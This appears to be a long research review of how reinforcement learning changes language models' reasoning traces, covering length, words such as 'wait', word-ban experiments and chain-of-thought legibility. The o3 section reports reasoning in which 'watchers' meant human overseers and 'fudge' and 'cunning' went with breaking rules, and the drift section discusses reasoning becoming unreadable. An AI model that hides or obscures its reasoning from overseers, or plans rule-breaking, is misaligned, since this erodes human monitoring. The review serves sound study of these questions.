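In *SRPO*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Kuaishou applied RL to the base version of Qwen2.5-32B. Training on mathematics alone steadily lengthened the model's responses, and it began to reason step by step on coding tasks as well. Training on code alone improved its coding but hardly lengthened its responses, and it often gave the program with no reasoning before it. Training on a mixture of the two lengthened responses only to a limited extent and produced weaker results in both subjects.

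They therefore trained on mathematics for 840 steps before adding code. In the second stage, performance on both subjects improved but length did not increase much, so more steps affected length differently once the tasks changed.

Zhang and colleagues also report that reflection was rare early in training and much more common later. They searched for expressions such as "recheck", "hold on" and "another way", but also for "wait", "but" and "maybe", and counted a response as reflective if it contained any of them.

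That measure, like DeepSeek's word count for R1-Zero, rises with response length even if the style stays the same. If a phrase occurs at random, on average once every 2,000 tokens, about 39% of 1,000-token responses will contain it, but 86% of 4,000-token responses will. The list also includes "but", which appears in all kinds of text. The count is therefore weak evidence that the model's wording changed. The examples are more informative. In one, the model used a new kind of check, writing a program to verify its solution to a maths problem it had solved in words, without being told to.

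RL can also lengthen traces outside mathematics. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained models on everyday requests with no single correct answer, such as writing a series of tweets. Each model wrote a plan and then a response, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored only the response. The plans and responses of a Llama-3.1-8B model with no prior fine-tuning both grew longer during training.

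Bhaskar and colleagues compared the plans their best model wrote before and after RL. After fine-tuning but before RL, the model tended to lay out sections and subsections in order and work through a checklist. After RL, it more often listed the constraints of the request, grouped ideas into themes and went back to revise earlier parts of the plan. Counting how often the model writes "wait" would miss this kind of greater expressiveness. However, the evidence depends on another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, which both proposed the traits and judged which plans showed them.

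### Why traces can shrink again

A task that requires careful work early in training may become routine later. In *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025) applied RL to programming questions, grade-school mathematics and common-sense questions. At first, the reasoning traces grew longer without any gain in accuracy. Then length and accuracy increased together. Length peaked around the point of best performance and then declined while accuracy stayed level.

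Singh and colleagues compare this shortening to a person who learns a new skill by thinking through each step and later performs it automatically. As evidence, they report that the trained models kept their performance with the reasoning text turned off. But performance on tasks the models had not trained on began to fall once the traces started to shrink, so the shorter text may reflect narrow specialisation as much as mastery.

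The evidence for a general pattern is weak. The runs averaged about two and a half hours, and the main chart combines several models and tasks. The models listed in the experiment's description don't match those in the results. Singh and colleagues also found that fewer traces were correct late in training, even though more answers were correct. But they counted a trace as correct only if it skipped no steps, so shorter traces could score worse even if every statement in them was true.

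Still, the pattern is plausible for a fixed set of problems. After each pass through the data, Zhang and colleagues instead removed the problems that the model always solved, and they found that this helped responses keep growing. A model that keeps training on problems near the limit of its ability may never reach the stage where shorter traces are enough.

Developers can also shorten the text deliberately. In the first stage of training their trillion-parameter model, Tang and colleagues summed the training signal over every token, so a long correct response had more influence than a short one. They also raised the length limit in steps. The model learned to reason at length, but its traces became excessively long and often circular.

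They then sampled several solutions to each problem, kept the shortest correct one and had the model cut what it identified as redundant. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on the results, then continued with RL. In this new stage, they divided each response's signal by its length because they expected the original method to make traces grow without bound. The model's total RL experience kept increasing, but its traces became much shorter partway through.

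Liu and colleagues had blamed the same division for lengthening wrong responses. Both findings can be correct, because the effect on length depends on whether the long responses in a run are mostly right or mostly wrong.

### Reasoning that resembles a conversation

Expressive reasoning can also resemble dialogue. Yeo and colleagues searched the web pages in OpenWebMath for phrases typical of an "aha moment" and found many in discussion forums, where people propose different approaches and correct each other. They suggest that long reasoning traces may originate in human conversation.

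In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that reasoning models improve by simulating an exchange between several points of view. They collected traces from R1 and QwQ-32B on 8,262 problems and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check them for four features: questions followed by answers, shifts of perspective, conflicts between perspectives and attempts to reconcile them.

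All four features were rare in ordinary instruct models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. After adjusting for the problem and the length of the trace, Kim and colleagues found that R1's traces were about 35 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3's to contain questions with answers, and 21 points more likely to contain shifts in perspective. The corresponding differences between QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct were 46 and 38 points. R1's traces were more conversational on harder problems.

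In one chemistry problem, R1 interrupts its analysis with "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene." DeepSeek-V3 works through the same problem without correcting itself and reaches a wrong answer.

Because the results are adjusted for length, they can't be explained just by longer traces containing more of everything. But they compare released models, and SFT on traces could explain the differences as well as RL could. Kim and colleagues' RL experiment is better evidence because it follows models through training. It used small base models and tested them on identifying misinformation and on the number game Countdown. The experiment rewarded only accuracy and format, but self-questioning and shifts of perspective still became more frequent.

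They also fine-tuned models on either conversational or monologue-like reasoning before RL. The models trained on conversational reasoning improved faster, particularly early in training. This suggests that the style can help a model learn, but not that the increase continues throughout RL. In Gandhi and colleagues' Countdown run with the same Qwen2.5-3B model, silent trial and error later replaced written checks.

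Kim and colleagues also changed how conversational a model was without further training. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1, they chose a pattern of internal activity linked to conversation, one that appears at expressions of surprise or realisation such as "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model played Countdown. Accuracy doubled from 27.1% to 54.8%, and all four conversational features became more frequent. Steering in the opposite direction reduced accuracy only slightly, to 23.8%.

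Other conversational features, picked at random, raised accuracy by about 4 points more than random non-conversational ones did, so the surprise feature was exceptional even among conversational features. Suppressing the surprise feature made the text less conversational but lowered accuracy by only 3 points, so most of the model's original performance did not depend on it.

Steering changes the model's internal computation as well as its words, so the result doesn't show that writing "Oh!" would have the same effect. Kim and colleagues estimated that only about a fifth of the gain came through familiar problem-solving habits such as verification and setting subgoals.

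### Does one dose-response curve fit?

If the length and expressiveness of a model's traces followed a dose-response curve, they could be predicted from the amount of RL. The most direct test is a run that Kou and colleagues started from the same Olmo 3 base model as RL-Zero. They used their own version of GRPO, without a KL penalty, and measured the results with the same settings.

| RL run from the Olmo 3 base model | Rate of "wait" at step 400, relative to the base model | The same, finished responses only |
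|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute's RL-Zero | 1.58 | 1.70 |
| Kou and colleagues, no KL penalty | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Kou and colleagues, small KL penalty | 0.97 | 1.13 |

One run raised the rate by more than half and another lowered it, after the same number of steps from the same base model. Steps are an imperfect measure of how much reinforcement learning a model has had, but correcting for that would only stretch or compress the curve's horizontal axis. This could not easily turn a fall into a rise unless the rate falls before it rises. But the released run had already reached 1.24 times the base rate by step 200.

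These results don't follow a single curve, even for one word and one base model. The full RL-Zero run roughly shows a rise followed by a partial fall, and Singh and colleagues report a similar shape for length. But RL erased "wait" in one experiment, and the rates for Olmo 3 Think stayed nearly flat.

The size of an increase also depends on how researchers sample the text. Kou and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 for the main RL-Zero measurements. When they lowered it to 0.6, the final checkpoint's rate rose to 76.5 per 1,000 tokens, while the base model's was 5.1. RL therefore multiplied the word's rate by 15 at this temperature, compared with 2.5 at 1.0.

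Repetition may explain part of the jump. At the lower temperature, 29.1% of the final checkpoint's responses reached the length limit, compared with 17.8% of the base model's, and a few responses stuck in a loop can raise the average sharply. For example, if nine responses of 1,000 tokens each use "wait" 5 times, and a tenth repeats it every ten tokens until it reaches 8,000 tokens, the combined rate is about 50 per 1,000 tokens, even though nine of the ten responses have a rate of 5.

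Earlier in the run, the sampling setting mattered much less. At step 400, the increase over the base model was 1.55-fold when the model always chose its most probable word, almost the same as at a temperature of 1.0. The evidence for an increase is therefore stronger than the evidence for its final size.

Comparisons between runs need the same caution. Kou and colleagues sampled each model with its recommended settings, with a temperature of 0.6 for Olmo 3 Think and 1.0 for RL-Zero. The gap between the models' final rates, 4.5 and 12.4, therefore can't be used to measure how SFT before RL affects use of the word.

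## Do phrases such as "wait" do any work?

"Wait" is a real but weak sign of a mistake. Models write it more often after an error than after a correct step, but most rechecks of a finished answer change nothing. The word itself seems easy to replace, since banning it usually lowers accuracy only slightly.

One view is that the phrases mark real reconsideration, with "wait" beginning the correction of an error. The best evidence for this comes from Kou and colleagues, who planted errors in half-finished solutions. The other view is that the phrases are mostly a habit of style, learned from training data and kept because it accompanied correct answers. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest support for this view, finding that over 90% of rechecks after a first answer did not change it.

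### "Wait" after a planted error

In this test, the model continues each half-finished solution twice, once unchanged and once with a planted error. A revision marker such as "wait" within the next two sentences counts as a hit if the solution contains the planted error and as a false alarm if it doesn't.

The hit rate alone says little, because a model that writes "wait" after every step would score 100%. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, therefore combines the two rates in two ways:

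d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well "wait" separates errors from correct steps, and is 0 if the word is equally common after both. The criterion, c, measures how readily the model writes the word at all. It is high when the model seldom does, and falls, sometimes below 0, as the word becomes more common.

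| "Wait" in Olmo 3 | Base model | End of RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| False-alarm rate | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| d′ | −0.07 − (−0.84) = 0.77 | 0.63 − (−0.66) = 1.29 |
| c | −½ (−0.07 − 0.84) = 0.46 | −½ (0.63 − 0.66) = 0.01 |

(Kou and colleagues adjust the rates slightly before converting them, and the last digits reflect rounding.)

Kou and colleagues describe the result as a more sensitive but more liberal alarm. If RL had only made the model use "wait" more freely, with d′ still at 0.77, a criterion of 0.01 would imply about 65% hits and 35% false alarms. The model had more hits and fewer false alarms than that, so "wait" had become more closely linked to errors. They had predicted that RL would weaken this link.

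A single "wait" is still poor evidence of a mistake. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 steps contain an error. At the rates above, the base model would write "wait" after 47 of the incorrect steps and 179 of the correct ones, so 21% of its uses of the word would follow an error. At the end of RL-Zero, the counts would be 74 and 229, and the share would be 24%.

The shift also depends on the training recipe. For revision markers of any kind, d′ rose from 0.57 to 1.09 during RL-Zero, and c fell from 0.11 to −0.24. In Olmo 3.1 Think, which had SFT before RL, d′ fell from 0.97 to 0.86 and c rose from −0.20 to −0.05. Readers therefore can't assume that a "wait" means as much in one model as in another.

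The test supports the first view only in part, because it shows that an error makes the word more likely but not that the model then finds or fixes the error. The researchers also inserted the errors themselves, and these arithmetic slips may be easier to notice than a flaw in the model's own approach.

### Why traces with "wait" are often wrong

Traces that contain "wait" are often less accurate, although one might expect them to be more accurate if the word led to useful corrections. *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability that a model gives to each word at the start of a new paragraph. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1, the probability of "Wait" averaged 25.8% in traces that ended in a wrong answer and 15.4% in those that ended in a correct one. "Therefore" was more probable in the traces that ended in a correct answer.

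In a larger study, *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) analysed more than a million traces. They trained small Qwen2.5 and Llama models with GRPO on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-car puzzle. They used GPT-4o to label traces in which the model both announced and made a change of strategy. Only 6.3% of traces contained such a shift, and shifts did not become more helpful as training went on. The main model was correct in 2.6% of traces with a shift and 16.4% of traces without one.

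Those pooled figures exaggerate the difference. More than four-fifths of the shifts came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved, with or without a shift. On mathematics alone, accuracy was 14.4% with a shift and 32.7% without. Comparing traces for the same problem reduced the gap to about 8 percentage points. On crosswords, traces with a shift were right more often, but the difference was not reliable once the researchers controlled for the problem.

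Even a gap within one problem doesn't show that reconsidering does harm, because a model has more reason to reconsider when its reasoning has gone wrong. In an invented example, a model gives 100 responses to a single problem, and 20 of them contain an early slip. "Wait" appears in 15 of those 20 and in 20 of the other 80, close to the rates at the end of RL-Zero. It leads to a correction in 5 of the responses with slips and never introduces an error into the others.

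| Responses | Number | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "wait" | 35 | 25 | 71% |
| Without "wait" | 65 | 60 | 92% |

The rechecks have raised overall accuracy from 80% to 85%, but the responses that contain them look much worse than the rest.

The same caution applies to R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues took questions on which it had reflected in at least one of eight attempts, sampled 100 new responses to each, and compared the accuracy of responses with and without self-reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate. Comparing responses to the same question controls for question difficulty, but not for whether an attempt was already going well. Liu and colleagues also leave open whether reflection helped R1-Zero explore during training.

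d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro conclude that shifts are symptoms of unstable reasoning and not a mechanism of self-correction. The first half fits the planted-error results well. The second half is harder to establish from accuracy gaps, and their models may be a poor place to look for the mechanism. RL raised the main model's accuracy on mathematics only from 31% to 35%. They also tested R1 itself, but it solved only about half of the problems in MATH-500, on which Kou and colleagues measured nearly 90% for a much smaller model distilled from it. Something in the set-up probably held R1 back.

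### Rechecking a finished answer

Kang and colleagues followed the answer within each trace rather than comparing one trace with another. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, and had a language model mark every line that proposed an answer. Human checkers accepted 94% of the marks in a sample. The researchers counted everything after the first proposed answer as reflection.

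Reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. For most models, fewer than 2% of the rechecks turned a wrong answer into a right one.

The 2% figure is less bad than it sounds, because when most first answers are right, even a good check will mostly confirm them. A better measure is how many wrong first answers the later text corrects, which can be roughly estimated from another experiment in the same paper. Stopping Qwen3-8B as soon as a small detector noticed a proposed answer saved 29.9% of the tokens and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. Stopping early therefore left 19.1% of the answers wrong, and letting the model continue reduced that by 3.8 points, or about a fifth.

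The models also rechecked their answers less on hard problems, where there were more errors to find, than on easy ones. On easy problems, they proposed a first answer early and then rechecked it repeatedly.

Training seems to improve a model's first answer rather than its later corrections. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after RL. In the 7-billion-parameter model, first answers improved by 7.7 points and the contribution of later reflection grew by 0.1. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3 points.

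Kang and colleagues found the same with SFT. They cut traces off after each of the first six proposed answers and fine-tuned models on each version, using the same number of training tokens. The models trained on the longest traces scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest, but nearly all of the gain came from more accurate first answers. Replacing examples of confirmation with examples of successful correction made no difference. They suggest that repeated checks expose a model to several routes to the same solution, so the text may be useful for training even when it does little to improve the answer in its own trace.

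None of this covers a "wait" that comes before any answer. If a model writes "wait" after its second step, fixes the step and only then proposes a result, the fix counts towards the first answer. In the pencil problem, the change from 59 to 69 would count as a correction. If the model had fixed the faulty multiplication before subtracting, its first answer would have been right and there would have been no correction to count.

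### Banning the words

The most direct way to test whether a model needs a word is to forbid it. Software can set the probability of chosen tokens to zero, so the model has to continue without them. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!*, Wang and colleagues (2025) banned 17 words such as "wait". According to Kou and colleagues' summary, RL-trained models lost little accuracy.

Another paper from the same year, *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* by Qian and colleagues, found contrary evidence. It reports that "thinking tokens" such as "hmm" coincide with peaks of mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, and that suppressing those tokens reduced accuracy.

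Hwang and colleagues also banned words. For each model, they chose the words most closely linked to right or wrong answers, and they averaged accuracy over three benchmarks.

| Model | No ban | Words linked to right answers banned | Words linked to wrong answers banned | Both banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.0% | 80.2% | 77.3% | 78.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 74.7% | 73.2% | 70.1% | 68.0% |
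| s1.1-32B | 70.2% | 74.9% | 71.2% | 70.9% |

For the distilled R1 model, the words linked to wrong answers were "Wait", "Alternatively", "But", "In" and "If". Banning them lowered its score by 3.7 points, which suggests that words typical of failing traces also help the model to recover. But banning more words lowered the score less, so part of the difference may be noise. QwQ-32B's list included "Alternatively", "The", "This", "In" and "If", but not "Wait", and a model may do worse without "The" for reasons unrelated to doubt. The third model, s1.1-32B, which was trained on only about 1,000 reasoning traces, did slightly better without its markers.

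Banning a word such as "wait" tests whether the model needs that particular word. The model can still recheck its work by writing "however" or silently calculating a second time. The zero-RL models that solve most of MATH-500 without ever writing "wait" also suggest that the word isn't necessary. A small drop in performance under a ban is therefore evidence that the word matters little, but it doesn't show that rechecking is unimportant. A large drop might only mean that the ban forced the model into unfamiliar phrasing.

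### Adding "Wait"

The best-known experiment in the other direction is *s1* (Muennighoff et al., 2025), which fine-tuned a model on 1,000 reasoning traces and then controlled the length of its thinking with a method called budget forcing. If the model was about to stop too early, software appended "Wait" and the model continued. If the thinking exceeded its limit, software ended it and prompted the model for an answer. The appended word could lead the model to correct a faulty step.

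Adding "Wait" also makes the model write more text, so the effect of the word is hard to separate from the effect of the extra length. Tarunokusumo and Cunha (2025), in *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, applied budget forcing to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They let it think for 256 tokens at a time, appended "Wait" between these segments, and tested it on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K.

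| Version of the model | 1 instalment | 16 instalments | No interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruct model | 32% | 52% | 58% |
| After SFT on traces from s1's dataset | 32% | 62% | 67% |

Accuracy rose steeply with the number of instalments, probably mostly because the models had more room to complete their solutions rather than because of the word. With one instalment, three-quarters of the fine-tuned model's responses had hit the limit, and both versions did even better when the researchers let them finish. A third version, which also had RL with a reward for short correct answers, reached 67% with 16 instalments and 65% without interruption.

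d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found a larger effect when they asked for a second attempt. After a first response, they queried the same model again with an added cue that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. About two wrong answers became right for every right answer that became wrong, and the gain was greater where the model had been more uncertain the first time. On crosswords the gain was under half a point. A spontaneous shift and a requested one thus had opposite associations with accuracy in the same models. That makes sense if the first mostly happens in failing attempts, whereas the researchers applied the second to every attempt, good or bad. But the cue is an instruction as well as a marker, and without a second attempt that omits it, nobody can tell how much the word contributed.

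Comparing "Wait," with a neutral word helps isolate its effect. Kou and colleagues inserted either "Wait," or "Next," after a correct step and let Olmo 3 continue. The final RL-Zero checkpoint then revised the step in 20.8% of cases after "Wait," and 5.5% after "Next,", according to a language model's labels. The base model's rates were 11.7% and 5.0%. "Hold on," had about the same effect as "Wait,", so any influence is shared by similar phrases.

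The labels were poor, as the judge caught only about a quarter of the revisions in a sample with human labels. Kou and colleagues had also planned to count changed numbers automatically, but that measure failed its check, with only 5 of 50 flagged changes confirmed. They call the test inconclusive.

### Does the model's answer change when it writes "wait"?

To track how a model's answer develops as it writes, Hwang and colleagues cut reasoning traces off at successive points, asked for an answer each time and recorded the probability of the correct one. In traces that ended correctly, that probability often jumped instead of rising smoothly. The researchers call a "wait" before the largest jump a "rethink", where the model typically tries another idea, and one after it a "recall", where the model typically double-checks a settled result.

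Hwang and colleagues' comparison of two models suggests that the amount of training data affects how well a rethink works. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was trained on about 800,000 examples and s1.1-32B on about 1,000. On correct traces, s1.1 wrote about one and a half times as many rethinks, but a rethink by the R1 model was about four times as likely to precede a rise of more than 80 percentage points. A model can learn the word from a small dataset without learning when it helps. However, they did not check how often such jumps follow other words, and they describe their findings as correlations.

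Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Aha Moments*, looked for uncertainty in the probabilities of whole sentences. In small models distilled from R1, sentences with "Wait" or "Is that possible?" tended to have lower probabilities than those that repeated facts from the puzzle. They interpreted this as uncertainty, but the difference is weak evidence that the model doubted its answer, because copied facts are easy to predict anyway.

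Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Reasoning Theater*, a study of the full R1 and OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss. They used probes, small classifiers that read a model's likely final answer from its internal activity. On easy recall questions, a probe could identify the answer long before another language model could tell it from the text. The model kept writing as if undecided, which Boppana and colleagues call performative reasoning. Stopping the model when the probe was confident cut tokens by up to 80% on those questions, but only up to 30% on hard science questions, with similar accuracy.

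That result supports the view that much of the text is habit. But Boppana and colleagues also found that changes of direction, such as backtracking and "aha" moments, occurred almost only in responses where the probes showed a large shift in the expected answer. They conclude that these moments reflect real uncertainty rather than being part of the performance.

This is compatible with the many idle rechecks that Kang and colleagues counted, because not every "wait" has to have the same function. If the expected answer shifts in the middle of a response, the response counts as one with a shift even if it ends with a routine "Wait, let me double-check." Long stretches of text can also be performative without containing any change of direction.

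A shift that accompanies a "wait" doesn't show that the word caused it. The internal change may come first and make both the word and the new approach more likely. To tell which, researchers would have to remove or replace individual "wait"s, some where a probe detects a shift and some where it doesn't, and compare what the model writes next. Hwang and colleagues also say that confirming what "wait" does would require interventions on single occurrences.

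## Does heavy reinforcement learning make reasoning harder to read?

Reinforcement learning (RL) can make reasoning harder to read, and OpenAI's o3 is the clearest example. Whether heavy RL does this to most models is much less certain. The best-known evidence from open models came partly from a badly configured server, and researchers who tried to train small models to reason unreadably mostly got ordinary reasoning with nonsense mixed in.

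In language drift, a model's wording moves away from ordinary human language during training. The text can still be legible, even if it is odd, as when a model begins every sentence with "The number of".

### Illegible passages in open models

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) tested 14 models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Ten were reasoning models: DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero, QwQ-32B, a large Qwen3 model and six versions of Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the traces for illegibility in chunks of about 5,000 characters. Text that scored above 5 was difficult to follow.

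In Jose's study, every reasoning model except Claude sometimes wrote illegible passages in its reasoning, then returned to clear prose for its answer. These passages usually came late in a trace and were more common on hard questions. In one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 wrote "benz Sibelius", apparently for benzyne, and some pages later "Mom likes y'all base abstracts". DeepSeek-V3, the chat model from the same family, almost never wrote like this, so Jose suspected that RL was the cause.

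Jose also tested whether the illegible text helped the model. Jose cut each of QwQ's traces where it began to turn illegible and made the model answer from what remained. Wrong answers rose by 36%. But when Jose sampled 100 responses to each question, the correlation between a trace's illegibility and its success was close to zero (0.06). A model might rely on whatever it has written so far, even if illegible text helps it no more than legible text would. The cut also removed any legible reasoning that came later, so some of the extra wrong answers probably came from stopping the model before it had finished.

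The results for R1 have not held up. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist reran Jose's code on the same 100 questions, three times each, but used a different company's servers. Anyone can host an open-weight model such as R1, and a faulty set-up can make it produce what nostalgebraist calls "token soup", a jumble of unrelated words that appears in final answers as well as in the reasoning.

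| R1 on GPQA Diamond, without answer choices | Jose's host | nostalgebraist's host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

On the second host, no response scored above 5. On the questions where Jose's traces had been least legible, R1 gave wrong answers 78% of the time on the original host and 48% on the second, which suggests that the original host was at fault. Both hosts apparently ran the model at the same reduced numerical precision, so precision can't explain the gap.

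Jose accepted in the comments that bad set-ups had contaminated the results and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jose added that the GPT-4o judge had sometimes given high scores to text that was merely hard to follow. The rerun covers only R1. Jose thinks the QwQ results depend less on the host, but isn't confident. Jose also points out that illegible reasoning could still help a model more than stopping would, even if legible reasoning would have helped more. The rerun didn't test that.

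### The unusual vocabulary of o3 and GPT-5

In a 2025 paper by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Schoen and colleagues reported that o3's reasoning traces used "illusions", "marinade", "overshadow" and "vantage" far more often than ordinary web text does. A faulty server can't easily explain this, because the same words kept recurring and became more common during training. According to The Decoder, some words had fairly stable meanings. "Watchers" often meant human overseers, and "fudge" and "cunning" were associated with breaking rules. The meanings of "illusions" and "overshadow" changed from one passage to the next.

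A reader can learn a word with a stable meaning, as people learn jargon, but no glossary would help with a word whose meaning keeps changing. The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview with Bronson Schoen, reports that the vocabulary grew sharply during capabilities training, the RL that comes before safety training, and that it grew faster on GPQA than on tests of alignment.

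A commenter on *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, a post by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, cites the paper's finding that "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in o3's reasoning as in web text. 1a3orn had suspected that researchers were picking out the one strange passage in a thousand, but withdrew the suspicion after seeing the numbers.

RL doesn't seem to have caused the worst passages, such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Schoen reports that this kind of repetition came almost entirely from later safety training, in which OpenAI applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to the chain of thought. Before that stage, o3's traces had new terms and shifting meanings but much less repetition. This surprised Schoen. It also means that the finished model's text can't reliably show what RL alone did.

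GPT-5's reasoning has some of the same features. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reprints a fragment from an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models' abilities. It includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", with empty quotation marks where words seem to be missing. The fragment was hand-picked, and more typical passages from GPT-5 are clipped, but a patient reader can follow them.

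A later OpenAI model, GPT-5.3-Codex, mixed languages more. According to its system card (the safety report released with the model), as quoted by a commenter on *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, 0.55% of its reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. Apollo found that the foreign words usually made sense in context, though they were more frequent when the model was stuck in a loop.

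### Can a weaker model continue the trace?

Readers may want to use a trace's reasoning as well as recognise its words. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested whether a weaker model could pick up a stronger model's reasoning partway through and finish the problem. The researchers collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, GPQA and logic puzzles from the American law-school entrance test. They gave two small models longer and longer portions of traces that had led to a right answer. A trace's "transfer utility" is the small models' average accuracy over all the cut-off points.

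| Model | Accuracy | Rank for accuracy | Rank for transfer utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81% | 1 | 11 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76% | 2 | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 4 | 3 |
| Magistral Small | 62% | 7 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 58% | 8 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 11 | 4 |

More accurate models tended to score lower on readability, but the correlation was weak (−0.39), and Kimi-K2 and R1 ranked near the top on both accuracy and readability. A finished model's accuracy is also a poor guide to how much RL it had. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models write concisely and skip steps that a small model would need, while R1 spells out nearly everything.

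R1 and QwQ, two of the models Jose had found illegible, came third and fourth. Besides the problem with Jose's host, the two studies measured different things. Jose used a judge to detect text that makes no sense, whereas transfer utility is higher when a trace shows its working, even at tedious length. Longer traces generally transferred better, but the ranking changed only moderately when Roytburg and colleagues adjusted for length.

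Transfer utility also has some practical value. On mathematics, small models were better at judging whether a trace was wrong when it came from a model with high transfer utility. On GPQA, this advantage disappeared after the researchers adjusted for length, probably because small models can't check chemistry or physics facts they don't know. The researchers did not test whether human readers would rank the models in the same order.

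### Why a reward on the answer allows drift

The observations so far compare finished models or follow a single company's model through training. Sullivan and Koller take a more general approach and ask what RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) allows in principle. They define the drift of a model π as

LD(π) = average over prompts x of Σ P(z, y | x) ln[P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x)]

where z is a trace, y is the answer after it, and P is the probability that human language gives to the pair. The sum is a KL divergence, the quantity that a KL penalty limits, but it measures distance from human writing instead of from a reference model. Drift is 0 if the model writes exactly as people do. It is large if people often write things that the model almost never would. Nobody can calculate P, so Sullivan and Koller treat it as a fixed unknown.

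Their first theorem is that RLVR puts no upper limit on drift. For the proof, they imagine a model that always writes the trace people are least likely to write, followed by the answer most likely to be right. They then blend it into the starting model, first as half of the mixture, then two-thirds, then three-quarters and so on. The answers are at least as good as the starting model's, so expected reward never falls below the starting model's, while drift grows without limit.

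The theorem shows that a model could reason in gibberish without losing any reward, but not that training produces gibberish. Under the proof's definition, an RLVR run is any series of checkpoints in which expected reward never falls, including one that jumps straight from English to nonsense. Real training moves in small steps and can only reinforce text that the model samples.

According to a second theorem, drift from human language does have an upper limit under SFT. A model's loss would be very high if it gave tiny probabilities to text in the training examples, so falling loss keeps it within a certain distance of the examples. The examples are a fixed distance from human language, and the two distances together limit the drift.

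The limit on drift from SFT may be large. If another model with strange habits wrote the examples, SFT would teach those habits. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a particular SFT run could drift further than an RLVR run on the same task. Safety training also made o3's traces more repetitive, which shows that fine-tuning can make a trace worse.

### Does limiting drift limit reward?

The most worrying result is the third theorem, which shows that for any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher expected reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers can't fully prevent drift without giving up some performance. They suggest this tradeoff may explain why R1 lost some accuracy when DeepSeek rewarded it for keeping to one language.

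The proof depends on the definition making an ideal model's drift infinite. An ideal model always gives the best answer, so it assigns every other answer a probability of exactly 0. People sometimes give wrong answers, so P is above 0 for those, and calculating the drift means dividing by 0. Any model with finite drift therefore falls short of the ideal and can gain reward by moving a little closer to it.

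This argument can hold even if the trace doesn't change. For example, people might reason soundly about a problem but miscopy the final answer one time in ten. A model could write the same traces they would and miscopy the answer less often.

| Chance that the model miscopies | Drift |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.14 |
| 0.01% | 0.60 |
| 0.0001% | 1.06 |

Drift keeps rising as the model becomes more reliable, although every trace stays as readable as before. Suppose another model responds just as people do half the time and writes pure gibberish the other half. Everything a person might write is half as probable for this model as it is for people, so its drift is ln 2, or about 0.69. By this definition, it has drifted less than the readable model that miscopies once in a million.

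Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their theorem can come entirely from the answers, but they argue that it still affects the trace's meaning. On a problem at the limit of human ability, people mostly write faulty reasoning followed by wrong answers. If a model wrote the same faulty reasoning but followed it with right answers, its words could no longer mean what they mean to people.

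A model can also improve by writing sound reasoning that people seldom find. A correct proof of a hard theorem is rare in human writing, but mathematicians can read it. Shifting probability from common failed attempts to a rare success counts as drift, yet it might make the trace easier to follow. Sullivan and Koller's theorem therefore does not prove that better performance requires unreadable reasoning. It also doesn't establish how much drift a useful gain in reward would need, and they have not yet tested it in an experiment.

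### Thirty runs on grade-school problems

If RLVR allows drift without forcing it, some other factor must determine when drift happens. Sullivan and Koller propose that drift is a side effect of discovering new behaviour. When a model can earn reward by sharpening what it already does, RL tends to keep it close to the base model, as *RL's Razor* also argues. When the task is new to the model, it has to find new behaviour, and its wording may change too.

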